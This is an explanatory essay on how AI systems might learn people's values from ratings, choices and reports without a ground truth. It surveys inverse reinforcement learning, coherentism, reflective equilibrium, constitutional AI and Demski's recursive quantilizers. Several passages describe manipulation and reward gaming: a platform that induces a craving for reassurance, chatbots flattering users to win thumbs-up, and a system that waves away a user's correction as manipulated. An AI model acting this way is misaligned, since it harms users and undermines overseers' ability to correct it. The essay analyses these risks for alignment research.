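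Even the Boltzmann result holds only while the environment stays the same. For example, a bakery might sell a surprise box that contains chocolate cake half the time and lemon cake the other half. One customer values either cake at 5. Another values chocolate at 1,005 and lemon at −995. The expected value of a box is 5 for both, so they buy it equally often. If the bakery starts putting lemon cake in 51 per cent of the boxes, a box is still worth 5 to the first customer but −15 to the second. A system that had wrongly attributed the first customer's values to the second would now buy the second customer boxes they ought to avoid.

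Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of data from the first environment can rule out this kind of error. On their measure, two rewards that perfectly fit the behaviour in the first environment can be as different as possible in the new one, however small the change in environment. The same holds if the system discounts the future differently from the person it learned from. An observer could reasonably remove the worst cases by assuming that no customer feels that strongly about lemon cake, but that assumption would rest on a prior belief about what people value.

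Later work has examined when the ambiguity matters. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people such as the cake eater, whose preferences can reverse as an evening approaches. It includes how the environment works in the model of behaviour, which makes it easier to see how much the conclusions depend on it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) emphasises that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data would serve the intended purpose equally well. A system that only reorders the customer's usual box can ignore the difference between chocolate and lemon. Ambiguity is a much bigger problem for a system meant to improve people's lives in ways they haven't yet tried, because it will use the reward in situations unlike those it learned from.

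### Deciding which choices are mistakes

Economists who advise governments can't wait for a general solution, so they look for particular choices that are clearly mistakes. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin give an example in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). A woman watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. It is far more plausible that she thinks the other side is "due" (the gambler's fallacy) than that she enjoys betting on change. But to call her bet a mistake, an economist has to assume that the value she places on money doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

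They call this assumption "painfully reasonable", and few people would dispute it, so the bet is neutral between rival views of what gamblers value. There is no equally obvious assumption for cake and chatbots.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed a more general procedure. They first treat one option as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when both are available. If she picks one in the morning and the other at night, her choices don't show which is better for her. An economist may then discard some of those choices, but only with evidence that the person misunderstood her options when she made them. For example, American visitors to London sometimes look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they plainly didn't notice the traffic.

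The procedure is cautious and requires the economist to give a reason for ignoring a choice. It helps less with the man who refuses cake at breakfast and eats it after dinner, because he knows what cake is both times. Discarding the evening choice would require evidence that hunger distorts his judgment, and someone who thinks a full stomach makes people underrate pleasure could discard the morning choice instead.

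### What engagement data leave out

Online platforms record huge numbers of choices, and many train their systems to increase engagement, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled why such data can mislead a platform about what its users want. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which carries on as long as the next item is tempting, and a deliberate side, which considers whether carrying on is worth the time.

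Suppose one user watches ten short videos because she thinks each is worth watching. Another would rather stop after the first, but after every video there is a 90 per cent chance that he starts the next without thinking, so he watches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 videos on average. The platform records about the same engagement from both. If it makes its videos more tempting, his sessions will get longer and leave him worse off. If it makes them more worthwhile, her sessions may get longer too, so the platform can't tell from an increase in viewing time which change it has made.

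Return visits are somewhat better evidence than long sessions, because people often think more about opening an app than about watching the next video. But the woman may open the chatbot out of habit, much as the second user starts another video.

Platforms can also change what people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that can make a person want something new may gain by doing so. Suppose a platform can score at most 8 points by serving the woman's present values. It could instead make her crave reassurance, which is so easy to supply that it would score 100 points if her cravings counted as her values, and nothing otherwise. If the platform assigns only a 10 per cent probability to her cravings counting, its expected score from creating the craving is 10 points, so it does better by changing what she wants. Her later choices would then appear to confirm that she wanted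 reassurance all along.

Users sometimes try to restrict their own use of an app, for example by setting a daily time limit. Suppose someone sets a limit in the morning and overrides it at night. Treating this as evidence that the late sessions are a mistake assumes that she judges better in the morning. That may well be true, and the company could look for support in what she says the next day and how she rates the conversations.

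## Combining signals: coherence without a foundation

The woman's visits, ratings and reports can each mislead, but the company could check each against the others. When they conflict, it needs some way to decide which to correct. Even people's answers to simple questions about money sometimes conflict.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

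- **The safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **The risky bet:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the two bets pay almost the same ($3.95 and $3.94). About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from the same underlying values, a student who chose the safe bet should also have asked more for it. But students chose the safe bet 51 per cent of the time and asked more for the risky one 88 per cent of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the risky one.

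Lichtenstein and Slovic calculate that random slips can't account for these figures. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. In a later experiment, 14 men played for real money and answered every question three times. Six still reversed themselves at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated the pattern with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

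Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. In another experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, differences in the possible loss affected only choices, and differences in the possible win affected only prices. Each kind of answer didn't reflect something that the other did, so neither is obviously the truth about how much a bet is worth to someone.

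In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein tries to talk one student out of the conflict between his prices and his choice. He had priced a risky bet at 550 points and a safe one at 400, but he preferred to play the safe one. Lichtenstein explained that she could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for 401. He would then have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. He admitted that his pattern of answers "ain't so good". But he thought that cutting his price for the risky bet below 400 would only make him look rational, and he still wouldn't have been happier playing it. Of the 11 men interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this *money pump*, and two refused to change anything.

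The money pump shows that the student's answers don't fit together, but not which of them he should change.

### Revising principles and judgments together

A coherentist would tell the student to consider all his answers together and give up whichever he is least willing to keep. Nelson Goodman described this procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies the rules of inference. People amend a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to amend.

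John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Rawls begins with considered judgments, which people make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgments, and revise both until the two fit together. Norman Daniels later distinguished *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which includes only judgments and principles, from *wide* reflective equilibrium, which adds background theories, such as theories of psychology and of how societies work.

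The woman could try this herself. Suppose she judges that the chatbot was right about her sister, and accepts the principle that a good adviser tells people when they are wrong. Then she learns that chatbots trained on ratings tend to agree with their users. She might doubt what the chatbot told her, or decide that she had wanted comfort from it rather than advice. Either change would make her views more coherent.

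Susan Haack compares justification to solving a crossword. A clue may allow several answers, and the words that cross it help show which is right. The solver may later revise those crossing words too. But a grid of interlocking words doesn't solve the crossword if the solver has ignored the clues.

Donald Davidson faced a similar problem in working out what other people think. Someone who hears an unknown language can't tell what a speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't easily discover those beliefs without understanding the words. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson proposed working out meanings and beliefs together under a *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. He later extended the approach to desires.

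*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an example of how other knowledge about a person can help with this. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If we know he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, if the woman is upset to hear that the chatbot flatters everyone, she probably wanted an honest opinion and thought she was getting one.

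Behaviour interpreted charitably is still not theory-neutral evidence, because the interpreter has to decide which mistakes a reasonable person might make, and that decision depends partly on what the interpreter finds reasonable.

### How people came to trust thermometers

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people built trustworthy thermometers without a true scale to check them against. A mercury thermometer shows only the length of a column of mercury. Converting that length to a temperature requires knowing how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but finding that out seems to require a thermometer that already works.

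People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust early instruments, which showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, because the readings mostly agreed with what people felt. They could then use the instruments to correct their sense of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, and people trusted that reading over what their hands felt.

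Investigators next looked for fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to anchor a numerical scale. These needed correction too, because water boils at a temperature that varies with the air pressure and the vessel. Even after investigators corrected for this, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air disagreed between the fixed points.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, though this didn't prove that they were right. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls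 this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage relies on an earlier standard and then improves on it.

The company could try something similar by using interviews to correct its thumbs-up data and later behaviour to correct the interviews. The history of thermometry shows that this can work without an initial ground truth, but human signals are harder to work with. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath without changing the bath much, whereas asking the woman about her evenings may change what she thinks of them. Glass and air also distort thermometer readings in largely unrelated ways, while politeness may distort both her ratings and her interview answers.

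Regnault's test wouldn't detect a shared bias toward flattery either. Thermometry also gained support as physicists found laws connecting temperature with pressure, heat and the work done by engines. Psychologists can predict some behaviour from what people say they value, but they have no comparably precise laws to check their measurements against.

### How much agreement is worth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out two standard objections to coherentism. The *alternative systems objection* is that incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent, like the descriptions of the cake lover and the anti-rational cake hater. The *isolation objection* is that beliefs can fit together without any connection to the world, as ratings might when engineers check them only against other ratings.

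To meet these objections, most coherentists give a special role to beliefs close to experience. They disagree about whether such beliefs need some credibility of their own. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that they do. If unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because people rarely make up the same story. But the reports need at least a little credibility to start with. A novel's coherence gives nobody a reason to believe it. BonJour replied, while he was still a coherentist, that the witnesses' independence was enough.

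Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and each witness gives the right one 30 per cent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. Each wrong answer then comes up about 7.8 per cent of the time (70/9), so each independent report multiplies the odds on its answer by about 3.9 (30/7.8). The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 0.43 to 1 after one report, 1.65 to 1 after two that agree and 6.4 to 1 after three. The first row of the table gives these odds as probabilities.

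| Witnesses | One report | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time, independent | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Right 10% of the time, independent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Right 5% of the time, independent | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Right 30% of the time, but the later ones copy the first 80% of the time | 30% | 31% | 32% |

In the second row, a witness is no more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, so agreement adds no support for an answer. In the third, agreement is evidence against an answer. In the last row, the signals share a source of error. If the woman's thumbs-up and her interview answers both mostly reflect politeness, the company learns little more from both than from one.

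In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche discusses a case like the second row, in which 20 witnesses independently accuse Smith, one of ten suspects. If a single accusation leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 10 per cent, 20 accusations leave it there too. Their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if Smith were innocent, but it would be just as remarkable if he were guilty, since each witness would still have had a 90 per cent chance of naming somebody else.

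Roche defends coherentism by arguing that coherence need only lead to truth when we don't know how reliable the witnesses are. He suggests treating each witness as equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar. Two such witnesses who name the same one of the ten suspects have a 90 per cent chance of being right. But one witness naming Smith would already raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 50 per cent, so these witnesses have credibility of their own in Lewis's sense.

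The calculation therefore favours *weak foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, which coherence can increase. The accuracy and independence of the signals are still part of an observation model that needs its own evidence, so this view doesn't bring back the given. The company could look for that evidence in cases where it can find out what people want in other ways, for example whether they prefer recipes in grams.

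### Why there is no general coherence score

Two formal results show that, however a company scores how well a set of signals fits together, it cannot in general rely on a higher score as a sign of truth, even when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two pairs of claims. Before any witness speaks, the probabilities are:

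| | Both claims true | One true, one false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Pair 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A separate witness then reports each claim. If the witnesses are good, meaning they are a tenth as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, pair 2 is more likely to be entirely true (85 per cent against 74). If they are poor, meaning they are half as likely to report a claim when it is false, pair 1 is more likely to be entirely true (35 per cent against 29). Pair 2 usually goes wrong only if both witnesses make a mistake, which is rare when they are good. When they are poor, pair 1's higher initial probability matters more.

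Whichever pair a measure ranks as more coherent, the other pair is more likely to be true at one of these two levels of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann find the same problem with sets of three claims, even when the two sets are equally likely to be entirely true before anyone reports them. They think their weakest assumption is that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. In his model, each witness is either completely reliable or answers at random, and nobody knows which. If *h* is the prior probability of what they say and *r* the probability that a witness is reliable, then the probability that they are right is

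(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

Suppose two witnesses agree that Smith did it (h = 0.1), and two others agree that the culprit is one of five particular suspects out of the ten (h = 0.5). If r is 0.5, the formula gives 93 per cent for the specific claim and 90 per cent for the vague one. If r is 0.2, it gives 58 and 69 per cent. So whichever pair of reports a measure ranks as more coherent, that pair's claim will sometimes be the one less likely to be true.

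Some philosophers question the assumptions behind these proofs, especially the way they define independence. Coherence also remains useful as a rough guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations in which, for almost all the main measures of coherence, more coherent sets were usually also more probable. It adds that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. The company can reasonably investigate when the woman's signals conflict, but it has to estimate how reliable they are to judge how much evidence their agreement provides.

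### Do a person's values fit together?

Coherence is also a better guide in some subjects than in others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI models can overcome errors in their training data because there is a "relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and lies don't fit into it. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) illustrates the idea with Nicholas Rescher's example of a three-by-three grid containing a single X. If we know that the X isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could in principle fill gaps in its knowledge of geography in the same way.

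Queloz doubts that this works nearly as well for values. His argument relies on *value pluralism*, a view he draws mainly from Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some unavoidably conflict, and that no common unit measures them all. Someone who believes that Paris is both west and east of Prague has made a mistake, but someone who thinks that honesty requires her to tell a friend something and kindness requires her not to may be right about both. She can still have good reasons to choose one over the other, and may properly regret what she gave up.

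If Queloz is right, removing conflicts between values can make a model's picture of what people value less accurate. He criticises a project that extracted normative requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency, because the filter could remove genuine conflicts. His conclusion depends on pluralism, which many utilitarians reject because they think one thing, such as the satisfaction of preferences, ultimately measures the importance of everything else.

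De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic. People can predict that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if they have never seen that person near a scorpion. They infer it from other things that nearly everyone values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx argues that AI systems could learn values in this way too, and so predict how people would feel about things that have never happened. He proposes that

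value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values.

In his example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. To add invented numbers, suppose she values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccination is worth 6 to her, provided she doesn't value it for any other reason. An observer can also infer from the vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu, but with less certainty, because she might be protecting her grandmother.

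These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Queloz is writing about what is true in ethics and politics, while de Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and lets readers substitute "desires" or "preferences". De Font-Reaulx's examples also concern means to an end. An observer who knows that Miriam wants a vaccination in order to stay well cannot infer from this how she would weigh honesty against comfort if she valued both for their own sake.

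They do differ over whether a common scale exists. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience suggesting that the brain calculates expected value in a single currency. A pluralist could accept that the brain needs such a mechanism to select an action, but deny that the mechanism measures how much each value really matters.

The company can therefore use coherence to work out what follows from the woman's aims. If she wants to stay close to her friends and her evenings with the chatbot leave no time for them, she probably has a reason to cut back. Coherence is less help in deciding whether the comfort she got was worth the time she lost, because her enjoyment and her regret may both be accurate responses to the same evenings. When two of Regnault's thermometers disagreed, by contrast, at least one had to be wrong, because the bath had only one temperature.

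### Principles that developers can revise

Some developers train models with written principles as well as ratings. In *constitutional AI*, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Matthew Brophy's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that this resembles reflective equilibrium but lacks an important part of it, a regular way for developers to correct a principle when it leads to an answer that people find unacceptable. Brophy wants revision to run in both directions, through a process that the public could accept as legitimate.

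OpenAI tried a version of this in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people to rank possible answers to contested requests and compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied. It changed the Spec on some points of disagreement but not others. OpenAI therefore treated people's judgments as evidence against the written principles, though it decided how much weight to give those judgments.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is where the company asks the model to adjust moral principles and intuitions in light of each other. Anthropic expects to revise the document, and hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the document's core values. But Anthropic also tells Claude to keep to a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, even when Claude can't immediately answer an argument for crossing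 them. A coherentist can accept such limits as a precaution, because a clever argument for a catastrophic act is more likely to contain a hidden mistake than to be sound.

Anthropic also acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's endorsement of it is not strong evidence that it is right, because training on the document influences what Claude endorses. In the witness calculation, Claude is like a witness who usually copies the first one. Agreement from people who reached similar principles without reading the document would be better evidence, provided they didn't all share the same bias.

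## Learning when no feedback is final

A coherentist can revise any belief in light of the others. An AI system that learned about values this way would have to be able to reinterpret any report, rating or choice. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) describes what such a learner would need. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should".

### Learning correct English

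Demski's main example is how children learn their first language. They hear people make mistakes, yet nearly all of them learn to tell correct usage from incorrect. None of the sources they learn from defines correct usage. Common usage includes errors. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is correct, and they do this more reliably than they produce correct sentences, but they sometimes misjudge. The grammar rules that teachers state have exceptions. A child who draws on all of these sources can still end up speaking better than her teachers.

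Demski thinks a system could similarly learn how to behave, treating approval, rules and examples all as evidence and none as a gold standard. Such a system could also outdo people by their own standards. A program that only imitates human writing will copy the spelling mistakes too, but if a program spelled perfectly and argued more clearly than its readers do, they would recognise that its writing was better.

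In a 2021 review, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a co-author who signs as Jérémy object that language has no single norm to learn. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and what counts as gripping varies from reader to reader. The woman with the chatbot has the same difficulty, because a good reply from a friend may be a bad one from an adviser. There is still no gold standard, and the learner must also work out which standard applies.

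### Feedback that can change its meaning

Training usually treats a label as certain. Demski considers two ways to let it be uncertain. In a *Jeffrey update*, a person might label a picture as 90 per cent likely to be a cat and 9 per cent likely to be a dog, so later evidence can overturn the label. But the person has to get those percentages right. With *virtual evidence*, she states only how strong the evidence is. She might say, for example, that a thumbs-up for flattery quadruples the odds that a user values reassurance, whatever those odds were before.

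Neither method lets the learner revise its interpretation of a label. Suppose ten thumbs-up, each multiplying the odds by four, have raised them from even to about a million to one, and the company then discovers that the woman presses the button to thank the chatbot. If the factor of four is fixed, only equally strong opposing evidence can bring the odds back to even. A learner with what Demski calls *reinterpretable feedback* can replace the four with a one for each press and return to even odds at once. It might also learn that somebody's feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

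A learner that starts with both model A (the accurate rater) and model C (the courteous rater) can already do some of this. But someone has to give it those models, the initial odds on each, and a rule for revising the odds.

### Learning how to learn

Engineers express what they want from training as a *loss function*, a formula for error that training tries to make as small as possible. Demski describes how the problem of choosing one keeps coming back:

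1. Engineers could write down human values directly. They don't know what to write, and a powerful system will exploit any gap between the formula and what they meant.
2. They could have the system learn values from people. They then have to specify how it should learn, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough.
3. They could have it learn how to learn values, starting from suitable assumptions about people. If it is to get those assumptions from people too, it needs another loss function for that.

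This is the regress of reasons, applied to loss functions instead of beliefs. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) raises the same problem about values themselves, since judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

Most engineers respond as foundationalists do, by choosing a level and trusting the loss function there. Demski wants the system to keep learning at every level, even though there are infinitely many. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski (2020) defends this much as Klein defended an infinite series of reasons. The system must be able to use feedback at any level, but people don't have to provide it at all of them. What the system learns at one level can fill gaps at another. For example, a preference for simple theories helps it choose between accounts of what the woman values, and between accounts of how people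 express what they value.

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up from 2021, Demski grants that nobody can avoid all assumptions, but objects that a loss function assumes far more than engineers intend. Engineers who mean "good things are roughly in this direction" end up telling the system "good things are precisely this".

### Judging how an answer was reached

Suppose two chatbots tell the woman that she was right about her sister. One has weighed what she told it, and the other has predicted that agreement will earn a thumbs-up. Feedback on the answer can't distinguish between them, so Demski also wants people to be able to give *process-level feedback* on how a system reached its answer.

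A Bayesian learner can use such feedback crudely, by deleting a hypothesis that somebody has found to be bad. Suppose it gives a probability of 20 per cent to a manipulative way of answering, 20 per cent to a near copy of it and 60 per cent to an honest way. A person finds the first and deletes it. The learner then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which raises the near copy to 25 per cent and the honest way to 75 per cent. The near copy is now more probable than before, although the deletion was a good reason to lower its probability.

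Adding a second system that learns from these deletions and polices the first may not solve the problem, because the second system might be manipulative too and nobody would be giving feedback on it. Demski therefore asks for a way to give feedback on the whole process, including the parts that handle feedback. This would require much better tools for seeing inside AI systems.

### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

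To show that these demands are not impossible to meet, Demski sketches a design based on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer needs a value function V that scores possible outputs, a safe distribution S that seldom produces catastrophic outputs, and a fraction p. It ranks the outputs of S by V and picks one at random from the top fraction p. If S supplies 1,000 replies and p is 10 per cent, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

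The quantilizer picks at random among high-scoring replies because V may contain errors, and the highest score may go to a reply that exploits one. Picking at random limits this risk. If p is 0.1 and one in 10,000 replies from S is catastrophic, then at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's choices will be, even if all the catastrophic replies get high scores. In general, the risk is at most c/p, where c is the risk in S.

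Somebody still has to supply V, S and p. In Demski's *recursive* design, other quantilizers choose them:

1. Every candidate is a package (V, S, p, o), where o is an actual output, such as a reply to the woman.
2. A quantilizer draws three packages. It takes V from one, S from another and p from the last, and uses them to select a new package.
3. Other quantilizers selected those three packages in the same way, using nine earlier ones, which came from 27 before them, and so on.
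4. The process aims for a distribution D that reproduces itself. If the quantilizer draws its three packages from D, the packages it selects are also distributed as D, so another level would change nothing.
5. The user draws a package from D and uses its output o.

People can object to a reply, to a method of scoring replies, or to a method of scoring those methods. The system treats each objection as evidence against the starting distributions that lead to what the person objected to.

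Many distributions may reproduce themselves, and Demski expects plenty of them to be "crazy". An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose every package is either honest or flattering, and each new one matches the majority of the three behind it. If 60 per cent of the packages are honest at the start, the share rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent over the next five levels. If 40 per cent are honest, it falls to 35, 28, 20, 10 and 3. All-honest and all-flattering populations both reproduce themselves, and the starting share determines which one the process approaches. Jérémy and the other reviewers also warn that a learner which judges itself depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and that such learners needn't all reach the same conclusions.

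Demski admits that the initial distribution is a weak point. Harmful packages in it could select innocent-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear, so nobody examining D would find them. People could remove harmful packages from the initial distribution by hand, but this wouldn't teach the system to recognise similar ones.

Demski thinks a more serious failing is that the rule for turning feedback into evidence about packages is fixed from the start. The system may discover better ways of interpreting people, but it doesn't apply them to the feedback it gets through this rule. The design therefore lacks the reinterpretable feedback that Demski set out to provide.

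*Recursive Quantilizers II* tries to fix this. People supply an initial value function that takes their feedback literally, and in later rounds the system reinterprets the same feedback using what it has learned. It might treat "weird" as a complaint in the first round and as a neutral remark in the fifth. Since all the feedback shapes the first round, the system can't completely ignore anyone.

The repair doesn't preserve the safety guarantee. With p at 10 per cent, each round can multiply the risk of catastrophe by ten, so a risk of one in 10,000 could become a certainty after four rounds. The system might get better at recognising catastrophes with each round, which would keep the total risk small, but Demski has no proof of this and suspects that quantilizers are the wrong place to start.

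Rohin Shah, who wrote the essay on ambitious value learning, raised a dilemma in the discussion. If the order of feedback matters, a few bad early signals could lock in a bad way of interpreting all later feedback. If it doesn't, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski replied that the system could restart its training whenever new feedback arrives, take the whole record literally, and then reinterpret all of it. The order wouldn't matter, and the system's interpretation would still improve. Demski conceded that constant restarts would be impractical, and the two never settled whether the reply works.

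### When the system changes the signal

Suppose the company defines the woman's values as whatever her thumbs-up ratings indicate. Its chatbot learns to make her crave reassurance, then supplies it and gets more thumbs-up. By the company's definition, the new ratings are correct, so the chatbot has served her values. Demski argues that manipulation comes from this kind of assumption, that people's values are exactly what their feedback indicates.

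If the company treats her ratings as fallible evidence, the system can account for having produced them itself. Suppose it can get a thumbs-up from 99 per cent of users whatever they value. The likelihood of a thumbs-up is then 0.99 under every hypothesis about her values, so by Bayes' rule the rating doesn't change the odds between them. Being able to discount such ratings is a practical reason to deny that any signal is final, and it doesn't depend on accepting Sellars's account of knowledge.

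But treating her ratings as fallible isn't enough to protect her. Armstrong and Mindermann's platform gained by creating a craving even though it treated the craving as doubtful evidence of what a user values. To avoid this, a system has to assume that her ratings can be right or wrong about something. It also needs some idea of which influences corrupt a rating. If the company tells her that chatbots tend to flatter people, her ratings may change too, but most people would call that informing her.

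The system can't easily learn from a person's ratings how her values differ from her feedback. Demski points out that the system can predict her feedback very well by assuming that her values are whatever her feedback says, so training it to predict better would favour that hypothesis. People have to reject the hypothesis itself, and they can use process-level feedback to do so.

Demski later proposed training a system to recognise *legitimate* feedback, which excludes anything it gets by manipulating people, and to keep its feedback legitimate. But a system that can dismiss feedback as corrupt may also dismiss a correction it needs. If the woman talks to her friend and then tells the chatbot to stop flattering her, it might, if it has a poor idea of legitimacy, dismiss her request as the result of manipulation by the friend. So its trainers must get most of their examples of manipulation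 right, even if no single example is beyond doubt.

### Past, present and future selves

The woman's values may also change without anyone manipulating her. In a 2024 review of ways to learn values without a ground truth, Joel Saarinen considers two philosophical proposals alongside Demski's. One is from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), in which Richard Pettigrew addresses how someone should decide now if she will value different things later. He proposes weighting each of her past, present and future selves and combining what they believe and value.

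Saarinen illustrates this with someone deciding how much of her income to save for retirement. The numbers represent how much each self values each option.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Half the weight on the future self, a quarter on each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

She should save 10 per cent if her three selves have equal weight, and 15 per cent if her future self has half the weight. If the other two selves share the remaining weight equally, the answer changes once the future self's weight passes about 37 per cent, slightly more than its equal share of a third.

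Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing the weights, but no formula. Past selves count for more if they made sacrifices. Someone who has spent his whole youth mastering the French horn should give that effort some weight before he drops music for physics. Future selves count for more if they share more of the present self's beliefs, hopes and fears, which usually favours the near future. By that test, a self who is decades away should get less weight in the retirement decision, but Saarinen's example gives her more because she is closer to retirement. Both reasons are sensible, and no record of what the three selves want could show which should prevail.

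In the chatbot case, the method would balance the woman's enjoyment of her evenings against her regret two months later. But it has no built-in protection against manipulation. If the chatbot gives her a lasting craving for reassurance, the method will count that craving among her later preferences.

The method also assumes that the future self's 10 and the present self's 9 are on the same scale. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms discuss the same problem in comparisons between people in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020). Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice thinks it would do her twice as much good as it would do Bob, and Bob thinks it would do her half as much good as it would do him. According to Narens and Skyrms, no fact about their feelings makes one of them right, because those feelings have no common unit. People instead settle on a convention, which could have been different.

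In the model, Alice and Bob take turns adjusting their estimates, hers down and his up, until they agree on a ratio. Alice gets the cookie if they agree on 1.2, and Bob gets it if they agree on 0.8. The outcome depends on where they start and how far each moves.

A system could learn to predict such conventions without discovering any truth about whose pleasure is greater. But the people in a convention may agree on something bad for everyone else, as in Saarinen's example of two people who agree to rob a bank. The model removes the need for a ground truth when comparing people, but it assumes that Alice knows how much she wants the cookie on her own scale. The company still has to find out what one woman values.

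### Feedback as an attempt to communicate

People often give feedback because they want to be understood, and a learner could use that. Wentworth (2020), in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, explains the idea with a guessing game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and can send Bob one of three messages.

| Message | Taken literally | Taken as a deliberate hint |
|---|---|---|
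| "My object is round" | Red circle | Red circle |
| "My object is red" | Red triangle or red circle | Red triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three | Blue square |

Bob reasons that if Alice had the circle, she would have said it was round, so "red" must mean the triangle. If she had the circle or the triangle, she would have sent a more useful message than the one about the pipe, so that message must mean she has neither. Wentworth turns this into a calculation. Bob starts with the literal meanings, then updates on the assumption that Alice chose the message most likely to make him guess correctly, and repeats this until his answers stop changing. Here they change only once. Other codes would work equally well if both players knew them, so the result depends on starting from the literal meanings.

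An AI system could interpret instructions in the same way, by considering what a person would have said if she had wanted something different. It could even treat its source code as a message from its programmers, and a bug as a mistake in that message rather than an instruction. If its initial model of people is accurate enough, it might then correct the remaining errors. Wentworth acknowledges that this solves almost none of the core problems, because the system still needs a good enough model of how people choose their words and some way to identify human values.

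Demski answered that the approach builds in a particular model of communication and that the system might never get beyond it. Wentworth largely agreed, saying there was "essentially no theory" of how it would. A commenter added that taking people literally can be more robust. If Alice carelessly says "red" when she has the circle, a literal-minded Bob still gives the circle a 50 per cent chance, while a clever Bob rules it out.

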